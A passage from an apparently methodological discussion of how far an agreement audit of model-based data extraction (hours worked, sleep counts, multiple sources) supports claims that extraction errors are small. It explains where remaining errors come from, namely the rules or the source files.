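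Two datasets with the same precision or the same agreement rate can give different regression results. A 7% disagreement spread randomly over people distorts a comparison between groups less than one concentrated in one group.

### What a narrow audit still rules out

Defenders of the audit can accept all of this and reply that it was never meant to certify the rules or the sources. Yang and colleagues conclude from it that extraction is faithful on average, and that extraction alone is unlikely to explain most cases where a source's answer differs from the truth. Shared rules weaken the first conclusion if "faithful" means more than matching the program, but they do little to weaken the second.

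A shared hint can give the model the rule for counting long working days, but the model has to get the fact that Taylor worked 9.8 hours on 6 January from the text. It also has to keep the sources apart, since the same person's profile and diary often give different answers. Some sources are predictably optimistic, which would help a model that was guessing. But the most common final answer is right 57.1% of the time, and the answers would have to be far more predictable than that for guessing alone to match the program on 91% of the atoms outside the nulls.

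Large errors would also lower the match rate sharply. With sleep counts spread evenly from 0 to 30, a model that added one night to each count matched 93.5% of the time. A model that missed every other night would halve each count and match only about 32% of the time, because nearly every count of ten or more would fall into a lower bin.

When both readings give the same wrong answer, the program reached it from the structured data, with no prose to misread. Unless the model made a separate mistake that led to the same answer, the error comes from the rules or the source file, and a better model wouldn't correct it.
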